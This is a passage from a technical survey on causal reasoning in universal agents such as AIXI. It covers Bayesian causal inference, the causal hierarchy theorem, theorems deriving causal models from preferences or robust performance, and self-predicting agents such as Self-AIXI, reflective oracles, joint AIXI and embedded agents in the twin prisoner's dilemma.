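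Lattimore and Rohde get almost the same numbers as the do-operator using only Bayes' rule. They start from a causal graph of the patients in the data, and give each variable an unknown parameter that describes how it depends on its direct causes. They then add a second copy of the graph for a future patient, where they set the treatment to a chosen value and remove the arrows into it. All the other variables use the same parameters in both copies, so data from the old patients provide information about the new one.

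A defender of causal models can reply that the method still relies on causal assumptions. It takes a causal graph as input, and the choice of which parameters the two copies share is a claim about what an intervention leaves unchanged. Lattimore and Rohde say that their model represents exactly the same assumptions as the graph. Their result counts against the view that causal questions need mathematics beyond probability theory, but it doesn't show that one can answer them without causal assumptions.

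Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, also examine what happens when a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, as in the casino. The estimated effect of the treatment then depends on the prior no matter how much data there is, although they add that useful bounds may still be possible. The effect can be calculated if the treatment works only through an intermediate step that the data include, and the hidden factor doesn't directly affect that step. Knowing that these conditions hold again requires a causal graph.

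AIXI's prior contains assumptions of this kind even though nobody wrote them down. A program with one rule for all players is shorter than a program with one rule for gamblers and another for AIXI. AIXI therefore initially expects an action to have the same effect whoever performs it, which is right for a lamp but wrong for the casino. In the treatment example, a preference for short programs may not help much, because a program that simulates Z before the treatment may be about as long as one that simulates it afterwards. Until AIXI has treated some patients itself, the choice of universal computer could determine which treatment it prefers.

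Similar assumptions allow an agent to apply what it learns about one mechanism to another. In *Bayesian Causal Induction*, Ortega (2011) connects the device with the green and red bulbs to a second device with a green and a red spinner. An experiment with the bulbs raises the probability that green controls red to 0.6. If the agent assumes that both devices follow the same law, its probability that the green spinner controls the red one also rises to 0.6. If it considers all four combinations of causal directions equally likely, that probability stays at 0.5. AIXI's probability would be in between. For example, if programs with a single law for both devices are three bits shorter, it is 0.6 × 8/9 + 0.4 × 1/9, or about 0.58.

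### Choosing what to leave alone

An agent can also use a causal graph to work out which experiments to skip. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a system that one can picture as two switches and a lamp, with a hidden coin toss determining how they are connected. On heads, switch 2 copies switch 1 and the lamp copies switch 2. On tails, each reverses the setting instead of copying it. The two reversals cancel, so turning switch 1 on and leaving switch 2 alone always lights the lamp. An agent that always sets both switches will light it only half the time, no matter how long it practises.

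AIXI would have the same trouble if its designer gave it only actions that set both switches. If it can also leave a switch alone, it has nine actions: one that leaves both alone, four that set a single switch and four that set both. It can then find the best one by trying them, without a graph.

The graph shortens the search. Once the agent sets switch 2, switch 1 has no effect, so the four actions that set both switches add nothing to the two that set only switch 2. Leaving both alone gives an average of the results for the two positions of switch 1, so it can't beat the better position. Four actions remain, and the agent still has to find out which is best, because that depends on details the graph leaves out.

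*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* extends this approach to actions that send different values to each thing a variable affects, as if a thermostat sent one temperature to the heater and another to the fan. It defines which of these actions could be optimal in some environment that fits the graph. Here too, the agent must learn the rewards. AIXI could treat such an action like any other if its designer made it available. In these examples, causal knowledge reduces exploration but doesn't change which action is best.

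### What would have happened otherwise

Some counterfactual questions concern the past, and no later action can test the answer. Let s be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, that AIXI cannot see. AIXI chooses action 0 or 1 and then receives a percept. In one model, the percept is s whatever AIXI does. In another, action 0 gives s and action 1 gives the opposite, 1 − s.

Both models give each percept a probability of 1/2 after either action. If every round has a new coin toss, their predictions for all future rounds are also the same, so they are the same chronological semimeasure. But suppose AIXI takes action 0 and receives a 1. In the first model, action 1 would also have produced a 1, while in the second it would have produced a 0. AIXI can try only one action per coin toss, so it can't find out by experiment which model is right.

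*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical version. Half of treated patients survive, and so do half of untreated patients. Two models give the same statistics for every possible trial but different answers about a patient who took the treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died without the treatment too, and in the other the patient would have survived.

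In Hutter's formula with deterministic programs, each program contains an answer to the counterfactual question, because it prints a definite percept for either action. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the same point about fully deterministic causal models, in which the results of all interventions determine the counterfactuals. But AIXI doesn't know which program is true, and its evidence never changes the relative weights of the two models, so any probability it gave to the counterfactual would come from its prior.

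An agent that maximizes reward never needs this answer, because two models that agree on the probabilities of percepts given actions give every policy the same expected reward.

Rewarding AIXI for correct answers to counterfactual questions would give it a reason to distinguish the two models, but would also make the difference between them observable. Suppose a court rewards AIXI for correctly saying whether the dead patient would have lived without the treatment. The court needs some evidence to judge the answer, such as a blood sample that shows how the patient would have reacted. Its ruling is then a percept that the two models predict differently, so AIXI can learn from it in the usual way.

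But a designer might want an agent to care about the counterfactual fact itself. For example, the agent might have to compensate only the families of patients whom the treatment killed, even if nobody could ever check. AIXI's rewards can't express this goal because they are part of its percepts. The agent would need hypotheses that contain more than AIXI's environments do.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

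Structural causal models are hypotheses of this richer kind. Each one calculates every variable from its direct causes and some unobserved background factors, and assigns probabilities to those factors, so it can answer all three of Pearl's kinds of question.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors tend to prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop. In the records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

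The causal hierarchy theorem says that for every structural model, there is another that agrees with it on all observations but disagrees about some intervention. For almost every model, there is also another that agrees with it on all interventions but disagrees about some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which one variable is a fair coin toss and a second variable copies it exactly.

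The theorem proves Pearl's limit on agents that only watch. It does not rule out causal inference from observations combined with assumptions, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues devote much of their paper to how to do this. A Bayesian observer can also assign a probability to any causal claim, but that probability will depend partly on the prior.

The theorem also doesn't prevent AIXI from learning the effects of the actions it takes, if nothing hidden influences those actions. Even if AIXI had tried every action many times, its data would almost never answer every counterfactual question, but its expected reward doesn't depend on the answers.

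AIXI's prior puts positive weight on individual computable hypotheses, so it isn't smooth, and the "almost" in the theorem doesn't carry over to it. A world in which one variable copies another has a short program, so the exceptions to the theorem may have considerable weight. This doesn't help an agent that only watches, because the gap between observations and interventions has no exceptions.

Pearl holds that structural causal models have settled which probabilities belong in the formula for expected utility. A correct model does supply the right probabilities. But the formula uses only the probability of each outcome under each available action, and an agent can often learn these probabilities by acting, without finding out which of many structural models is true.

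## Deriving a causal model from preferences or competence, 2017 to 2026

A designer can build causal structure into an agent, such as AIXI's fixed arrows from actions to percepts. Causal structure can also be implied, meaning that it follows from some other property of the agent. If every agent that has coherent preferences, or every agent that performs well enough, must have a causal model, then a designer could aim for coherence or performance and get the causal model as a by-product.

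### Bets after an intervention

Savage derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences among acts. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, does the same for causal beliefs. The agent first chooses an intervention, which sets some variables and leaves the others to nature. It then chooses among bets on those others. These choices reveal what it believes after each intervention.

Schenone's example concerns the ability, education and lifetime earnings of a Mr. Kane. An analyst who learns that Kane earned a degree may bet on high earnings partly because the degree is a sign of ability. If the analyst had forced Kane to get the degree, it would no longer be a sign of his ability, and the analyst might bet differently.

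For a given agent, education causes earnings if forcing a different level of education, with every other variable held fixed, can change the agent's bets on earnings. An agent that believes the earlier barometer story gives fallen mercury a probability of 0.9 after someone forces the pressure down and 0.1 after someone forces it up, so it treats pressure as a cause of the mercury level. Its probability of low pressure stays at 0.2 after someone forces the mercury down, so it does not treat the mercury level as a cause of pressure.

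Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility after every intervention, and that its list of variables leaves out no common cause. Three axioms then connect causes with probabilities:

- Causation never runs in a circle.
- Each cause of a variable provides information about it that the other causes do not.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, then an agent that knows the causes of both learns nothing about one from the other.

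An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if a causal graph represents its beliefs after every intervention, and that graph is unique. A fourth axiom says that once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, its beliefs about the variable are the same whether it observed those values or set them. The agent's beliefs after an intervention then equal Pearl's P(y | do(x)) and can be calculated from the graph and the agent's ordinary conditional probabilities.

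The economists Heckman and Pinto have criticized the ban on circles because price and quantity in a market seem to determine each other. Schenone replies that the equations for a market in balance describe which values go together, but not how the market reached them. Today's prices may cause today's quantities, which cause tomorrow's prices, a sequence with no circle.

### Reading beliefs from indifference

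In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive a structural causal model from how an agent ranks plans such as "if the lamp is dark, press the button; otherwise do nothing". This richer kind of model can also answer counterfactual questions. The agent cares directly about how the world turns out, so it doesn't place bets.

One approach is to infer an agent's causal beliefs from its indifference between actions. Suppose an agent that likes light is indifferent between only pressing a button and pressing it while also forcing a lamp to be lit. Forcing the lamp to be lit adds nothing for the agent, so it must believe that pressing the button lights the lamp.

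The first of their five axioms implies, among other things, that two plans are equally good if they prescribe the same interventions in all circumstances. Under the second, the background factors determine everything else, so the agent has no doubt about the equations that connect the variables. The third requires every variable to have some value after any intervention. The fourth requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and the fifth again rules out circular causation.

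An agent's preferences satisfy all five exactly when it maximizes expected utility according to some causal model, with probabilities for the background factors and utilities for outcomes. But several models may fit the same preferences. If the agent doesn't care whether the lamp is lit, it will be indifferent between forcing the lamp on and forcing it off, so nobody can tell from its choices what it thinks the button does. The model is unique only if the indifference test always singles out one value.

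The theorem covers single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave sequences of interventions, which AIXI's problem consists of, to future work.

### Whether the axioms produce the causation

Both theorems start from preferences over interventions, so they assume the distinction between seeing and doing. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms left open whether an agent's probabilities for outcomes were evidential or causal. Schenone avoids this ambiguity by asking the agent separately about a forced degree and an observed one. An agent that could not understand the question about a forced degree would lack the preferences the theorem requires.

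The theorems derive which variables cause which. Schenone proves from conditions on choice that causal relations form a graph, which Pearl assumes. The theorems also show exactly which choices would reveal causal beliefs. But they give no reason to expect such beliefs in an agent that has only ever thought about correlations.

Both theorems also exclude some sensible agents. Ortega and Braun's device has a green and a red bulb, and one controls the other. Suppose an agent considers both directions equally likely. If it switches the green bulb on, it gives the red bulb a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 of being on. If it switches the green bulb off, that probability is 0.375. The same holds with the colours swapped. By Schenone's definition, each bulb then causes the other, which breaks the rule against causal cycles. Adding a variable for which bulb is in control doesn't help,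 because the rule covers all its values together. Halpern and Piermont's fifth axiom rules out this agent for the same reason, provided that the agent cares about the bulbs. Both theorems therefore describe agents that have already settled the direction of causation, which AIXI has to learn.

Halpern and Piermont mention a 2023 proposal by Alexander and Gilboa that is closer to AIXI's prior. The proposal is to understand causality through shorter descriptions, measured by program length.

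### Good decisions after a change in the world

The second route starts from performance. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state by a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

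Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove a stronger claim about agents that keep making good decisions when the world changes. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so the doctor must work out how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

Formally, the agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The world changes through "local interventions", which fix a variable, shift it or otherwise transform its value independently of the other variables. The change may also be a random mixture of several interventions. The agent knows which intervention occurred or, for a mixture, the probabilities.

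A small example shows how an observer can recover a causal model from such an agent's decisions. The agent guesses whether a barometer's mercury is down or up, without seeing it, and earns 1 for a correct guess. The observer knows the payoffs but not how the barometer works. With probability q, someone forces the air pressure low, and otherwise someone forces the mercury up. The agent knows q, and its expected payoffs are:

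Guess "down": 0.9q

Guess "up": 0.1q + (1 − q)

These are equal when q is about 0.56, so the agent switches from "up" to "down" there as the observer raises q from 0 to 1. The switch comes at q = 1/(2p), where p is the probability that mercury falls at low pressure, so the observer can infer that p is 0.9.

A similar test with the pressure forced to normal shows that the mercury falls with probability 0.1. The pressure must therefore affect the mercury, and since causal graphs have no loops, the mercury can't affect the pressure. A third test, in which nobody forces the pressure, shows that the mercury falls with probability 0.26, so the pressure must be low on 20% of days. The observer now has the complete causal model, although the agent has only guessed "up" or "down".

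An agent that believed that mercury drives pressure could know the same joint distribution of the two. But after someone forced the pressure low, it would still expect the mercury to fall only 26% of the time, so it would guess "up" and be wrong nine times out of ten.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never sees. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

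If the agent is nearly optimal, the observer recovers only an approximate model. With an allowed regret of 0.05, the agent in the example could switch anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.58, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

They also prove the converse, that an agent with a correct causal model can work out the best decisions after any of these interventions, for any utility function over the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. For these tasks, having an approximate causal model is therefore equivalent to making good decisions after every one of these interventions.

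### What the first performance theorem assumes

The proof needs several conditions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility directly but doesn't change anything else that matters to the utility. Guessing where the mercury is qualifies, but pushing it to change the weather would not.
- No single decision rule is best whatever the probabilities in the environment.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables exist.
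- The agent decides well after every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe.

Richens and Everitt expected that the first condition mainly simplified the proof. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential decisions that do affect the environment.

The theorem depends mostly on the last condition, which is already causal. An agent that responds correctly when told that someone forced the pressure low must have information about what forcing the pressure does. The theorem is not circular, however, because the observer recovers the relations among hidden variables from seeing only how one decision changes. It also shows that no set of rules of thumb could perform as well without containing that information. A giant table listing the best decision for every intervention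 would count as a causal model in this sense, because one could calculate the model from the table.

The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could acquire this competence. Richens and Everitt say that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can make the agent reliable after every change. The theorem therefore extends Pearl's limit on what a passive observer can infer to how well such an observer can act.

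### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see completely, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and its policy takes a goal as an extra input.

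A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves a goal at least 40% of the time if the best agent would achieve it 50% of the time.

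An observer can recover the environment's probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals about repeated trials. Suppose the agent must press the button ten separate times on the lamp whose button works nine times in ten. It must commit in advance to one of two results, that the lamp will light at most r times or that it will light more than r times, and it succeeds if that result occurs. When r is 8, "more than 8" has a probability of 0.74, so an optimal agent chooses it. When r is 9, "at most 9" has a probability of 0.65, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the button works between 84% and 93% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range would shrink to about 89.4% to 90.4%.

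Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P of moving to a given state is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.9, n is 101 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.04. A failure rate of 0.9 raises this limit to 0.13, but increasing n to 10,001 lowers it to 0.013. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it keeps the same failure rate over very long goals. An agent may still know little about rare events. When P is 0.001 and n is 101, the limit is 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, more than four times the probability itself.

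Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model, because they only need to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about each action's probability of success from an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell at about the rate the formula suggests.

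Savage's theorem can assign beliefs to an agent whose picture of the world is entirely wrong, while Richens and colleagues recover the world's real probabilities. But they show only that their agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### How much causal knowledge the goals require

The recovered model gives the probability of the next state for each state and action. It describes the causal effects of the agent's own actions, but it can leave open how different parts of a state affect each other. If pressure and mercury change within the same time step, the same probabilities fit both a model in which pressure moves the mercury and one in which the mercury changes the pressure. An agent can then achieve every goal perfectly without knowing which model is true.

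Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that only has to achieve goals with its usual actions needs to know what those actions do. If someone else might interfere with a barometer, the agent also needs to know how the barometer works.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines the theorem's assumptions. It proves that for any agent that isn't optimal, one can construct a combined goal on which the agent's failure rate exceeds any given limit below 1. An imperfect agent therefore can't meet a single such limit on all goals. This is a fair criticism of how Richens and colleagues state their theorem, but it applies less to their proof, which uses only a small set of n goals. The paper also shows that good performance on a subset of goals can still guarantee an accurate model of a particular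 transition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes and to agents that choose at random. A randomizing agent must still represent its environment, but an observer recovers a less accurate model from the agent.

### Whether these theorems cover AIXI

Nobody seems to have proved that either performance theorem covers AIXI. AIXI's design already includes a model, its mixture over environments, so the question is whether performing well would require that model to be accurate about actions AIXI doesn't take.

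AIXI would not need an accurate causal model to perform well in one environment with one reward signal. For example, if it must choose between two levers and the left one is better, it can be quite wrong about the right lever's reward without losing any reward itself. The theorems that derive a causal model from competence avoid this problem by requiring good performance across many changes to the environment or many goals.

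One could try to apply these theorems to AIXI by announcing each change or goal in a percept and rewarding AIXI accordingly. Its policy would then contain a response to every possible announcement. But the theorems also require a limit on how bad those responses can be, and AIXI has no such limit in general because its prior can be bad. In some classes of environments without traps, the self-optimizing theorem does limit the average loss over time, but an agent could meet that limit and still fail whenever it received a rare goal.

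Richens and colleagues describe a variant that looks more promising. If an agent achieves goals nearly as well as its own model allows, their procedure recovers that model, whether or not the model is true. AIXI is optimal by the standard of its own mixture, but the variant still assumes a finite set of states and fixed probabilities, whereas AIXI's predictions depend on its whole history. Even a version without these restrictions would recover only AIXI's beliefs. For the agent at the two levers, these would include its mistaken probability of 0.05 that the right lever pays 1.

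Two other papers from 2026 study agents in situations closer to AIXI's. The agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* receive no label for the task or environment and see only their own history, so their memory has to contain whatever they know about the world. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment has changed and updates its beliefs about the change and the current state together. This resembles how AIXI updates its beliefs over environments, but the designer supplies a causal model in which each change is an intervention.

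If someone proved the link for goals, the result would support AIXI's format, because the model that Richens and colleagues recover, like an AIXI environment, gives the probabilities of what happens next given the agent's action. But their proof relies on the same built-in assumption as AIXI, that nothing hidden can influence both the agent's action and the result. In their proof, this holds because the agent sees the complete state and chooses by a fixed rule from its history and goal.

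## Universal agents that predict their own actions, 2023 to 2026

AIXI considers every environment that a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI's own choices in this way. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses. This means that if two AIXIs play a game, neither has a "grain of truth" about the other, so the theorem that would guarantee their predictions converge doesn't apply.

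Adding the missing hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google explain why with two players who each have a list of policies the other might follow and work out the best response to it. If the first player's best response is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's predictions. The second player may then have a new best response that is missing from the first player's list, and adding that one can change the first player's best response again. A solution has to be a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

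An agent that predicts its own actions has this difficulty even when it is alone, because it needs a hypothesis that describes itself.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI in 2023. Like AIXI, it has a mixture over environments, but it also has a mixture over policies that it might be following. It updates the environment mixture only on percepts and the policy mixture only on actions, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

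Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as its policy mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. For example, if it starts out expecting to play chess at random, it picks the move that would be best if random play followed. After seeing itself choose moves this way for a while, it expects to play better in future. Its estimates then reflect two good decisions in a row, and more as the process repeats.

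Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain conditions. One condition, called a grain of truth, is that the policy mixture must give positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy. They didn't show that any suitable class of policies exists. Another condition limits how badly the agent may underrate actions it doesn't take.

Kim and Lee's AIQI also has to predict itself in a sense, because the rewards it estimates for each action depend partly on what it will do later.

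### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such self-containing classes using reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", where the program can itself consult the same oracle.

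Reflective oracles avoid the paradox this seems to invite because they may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold p in the question. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always print 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always print 1. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

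A program can find any other program's probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle about different values of p. It can therefore work out what a mixture of all such programs predicts and which action is best under that mixture. An agent that does this is itself one of the programs in the mixture. Fallenstein and colleagues used this to construct reflective AIXI, which can have accurate hypotheses about other agents like itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI underappreciated, partly because it may be easier to approximate than AIXI. Reflective oracles also supply the class of policies that Self-AIXI lacked.

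A reflective oracle must answer questions even about programs that run forever without output. It splits their missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, which affects the mixture's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues designed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions only about the mixture's predictions and leaves the missing probability out. But this design requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

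With either device, all the agents must consult the same oracle, which in effect settles their predictions of one another in advance. Real agents that meet for the first time have nothing comparable. An oracle also doesn't determine whether an agent should treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI don't, but an agent with a joint model can.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI predict itself is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It needs no oracle, and researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

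Each hypothesis νᵢ now gives probabilities for complete histories. After history h, joint AIXI predicts the percept that would follow action a as

P(e | h, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a)

where wᵢ(h, a) is proportional to the prior weight wᵢ times νᵢ(ha), the probability the hypothesis gives to the history and the action together. The weights therefore depend on the action that the agent is considering. In one hypothesis, say, the lamp's button works and the agent presses it with probability 0.9. In another, the button is broken and the agent presses it with probability 0.1. If the two start out equally likely, joint AIXI expects light with probability 0.9 if it presses. AIXI would say 0.5, and so would Ortega's imitator, which uses the same kind of mixture but ignores the action probabilities. Joint AIXI plans many steps ahead with these predictions, so it follows the action-evidential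 theory of Everitt and colleagues.

Wyeth and Hutter tested this predictor on a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. If this environment has a weight of 1/1000 in AIXI's mixture, the mixture gives the true sequence of rewards a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the sequence and whatever the actions. This limits how many bad predictions AIXI can make. But for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the true rewards shrinks towards zero.

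Joint AIXI is vulnerable because its hypotheses must also predict the actions. A hypothesis that copies perfectly but gives each action probability one half loses half its weight at every step. A hypothesis that predicts the actions better can end up with more weight, even if it predicts rewards less accurately.

The proof relies on adversarial actions, which are chosen to defeat the predictor and which no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter considered this worst case because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, come from outside the agent's own hypothesis class, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. But joint AIXI may never choose the actions that would mislead it, and nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

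The failure also disappears if one rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to one. With this normalisation, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if the actions are adversarial. So even in the original mixture, the wrong reward becomes much less probable than the right one. For example, the mixture might give the right reward a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 to the history ending there. Rescaling raises the 0.6 to 0.998. Without rescaling, the missing probability can still distort decisions if it is larger after one action than after another. Whether normalisation also helps in environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

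Wyeth and Hutter also describe a third mixture. It takes each hypothesis about complete histories, discards the part that predicts actions, and updates the weights on percepts alone, as Ortega's imitator does. Because its hypotheses include both AIXI's predictor and joint AIXI's, it dominates both, meaning that it gives every sequence of percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability that either of them does. The evidential predictor gains weight if treating actions as evidence improves predictions of percepts, and loses weight otherwise. They remark that the mixture gives some weight to both EDT and CDT but scores them by CDT's standards. An agent using it wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether its actions are evidence, although experience would settle the question only for the actions it takes.

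### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine a joint model with an oracle. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts and may contain other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both. The mixture ρ of all these universes therefore includes a prediction of the agent's own behaviour, but the agent doesn't have to act as predicted. To choose a policy π, it puts π in place of the self-prediction and keeps the predictions of percepts:

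π(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The "embedded best response" is the policy with the highest expected reward under this product. An agent that follows it behaves differently from one with AIXI's format only if the prior correlates the agent's policy with its environment.

The agent predicts percepts with ordinary conditional probabilities, so it follows action-evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues choose this theory over a causal one because it opens up ways to cooperate that a causal agent doesn't have, and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

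Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist. The first assumes that cooperating is the right result, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The second concerns convenience, and Ortega and colleagues blamed this same feature of sequence models for self-delusion. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that intervention suits an agent outside the system it models, whereas an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe like any other. But an event inside the universe still has some effects and not others, and an embedded agent may care which effects its decision has.

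The grain of truth does weaken Ortega's objection. In the example of worlds A and B, if one of them is drawn at random each round, an agent that believes it acts like an informed expert expects to succeed 82% of the time but succeeds only half the time. If it also has the hypothesis that it is uninformed, each round gives it an average of 0.38 bits of evidence for that hypothesis. After twenty rounds the odds have shifted in its favor by a factor of about 190, and the agent has largely stopped treating its own choices as signs of which world it is in. Ortega and Braun's conditioning agents couldn't make this correction because all their hypotheses were about experts. The correction takes time, however, and requires the situation to recur.

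### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent can gain from treating its actions as evidence. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice. In the twin version, the other player is a copy of the agent. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin makes the same move as the agent with probability p, whichever move that is. EDT gives these values:

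Cooperate: 3p

Defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

A causal agent assigns its twin's cooperation a probability q that doesn't depend on its own move. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is better by q + 1, so the causal agent defects whatever q is, even against a perfect copy. Two causal twins get 1 each, while two evidential twins get 3 each.

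This result assumes that the causal agent knows the twin chooses separately. AIXI doesn't start with that knowledge. One of its hypotheses is an environment that copies AIXI's move, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example, and rewards AIXI accordingly. Meulemans and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent with beliefs in AIXI's format can learn to cooperate if it gives this hypothesis enough weight. Such an agent believes that its cooperation causes the twin's, which is false but predicts the twin's moves perfectly.

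They also describe twins who don't know that they are twins. The two play many rounds, each caring only about the current one, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each assigns some prior probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise expects a policy drawn at random. With these payoffs, each cooperates once the probability it assigns to a copy exceeds one half.

Suppose this probability starts at 0.1 and each round of mutual defection eliminates half of the remaining policies by weight. Under the copy hypothesis, one player's defections follow from the other's, so each round doubles the odds of that hypothesis, from 1 to 9 at the start to 16 to 9 after four rounds. The twins therefore defect four times and then cooperate forever. But if policies that always defect make up a fifth of the weight, the odds can rise at most fivefold, to 5 to 9, and the twins defect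 forever.

Game theorists usually describe a stable outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for what actually happens. Twin agents that cooperate and believe they always make the same move satisfy this definition.

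Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian players with a grain of truth come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues similarly prove that in a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves, their embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards, any deterministic policies, however bad, can form such an equilibrium given certain beliefs, because an agent may believe that every departure from its policy leads to disaster.

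### Whether simplicity implies similarity

Correlated beliefs do not have to be assumed separately. Suppose an agent's program is 100 bits long. Describing two different agents of this length in a universe takes about 200 bits, but describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 100. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes always correlates policies with environments, whichever universal computer defines the program lengths. For any factor, however large, some policy and environment have a joint weight greater than that factor times the product of their separate weights.

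This seriously challenges AIXI's format, in which an environment's weight doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Applying Occam's razor to the whole universe, including the agent, doesn't produce such weights.

Meulemans and colleagues also suggest that simplicity favours a high prior probability that another agent is a copy. That conclusion is weaker, because although each pair of different agents has much less weight than a pair of copies, there are far more pairs of different agents. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, which make about 2¹⁰⁰ pairs of copies and 2²⁰⁰ pairs in all, and the larger number offsets the smaller weights. The prior probability of a copy then depends mostly on how many bits it takes to write "run this program twice" compared with "run these two programs", which depends on the choice of universal computer. In the repeated game above, that choice could determine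 whether the twins ever cooperate.

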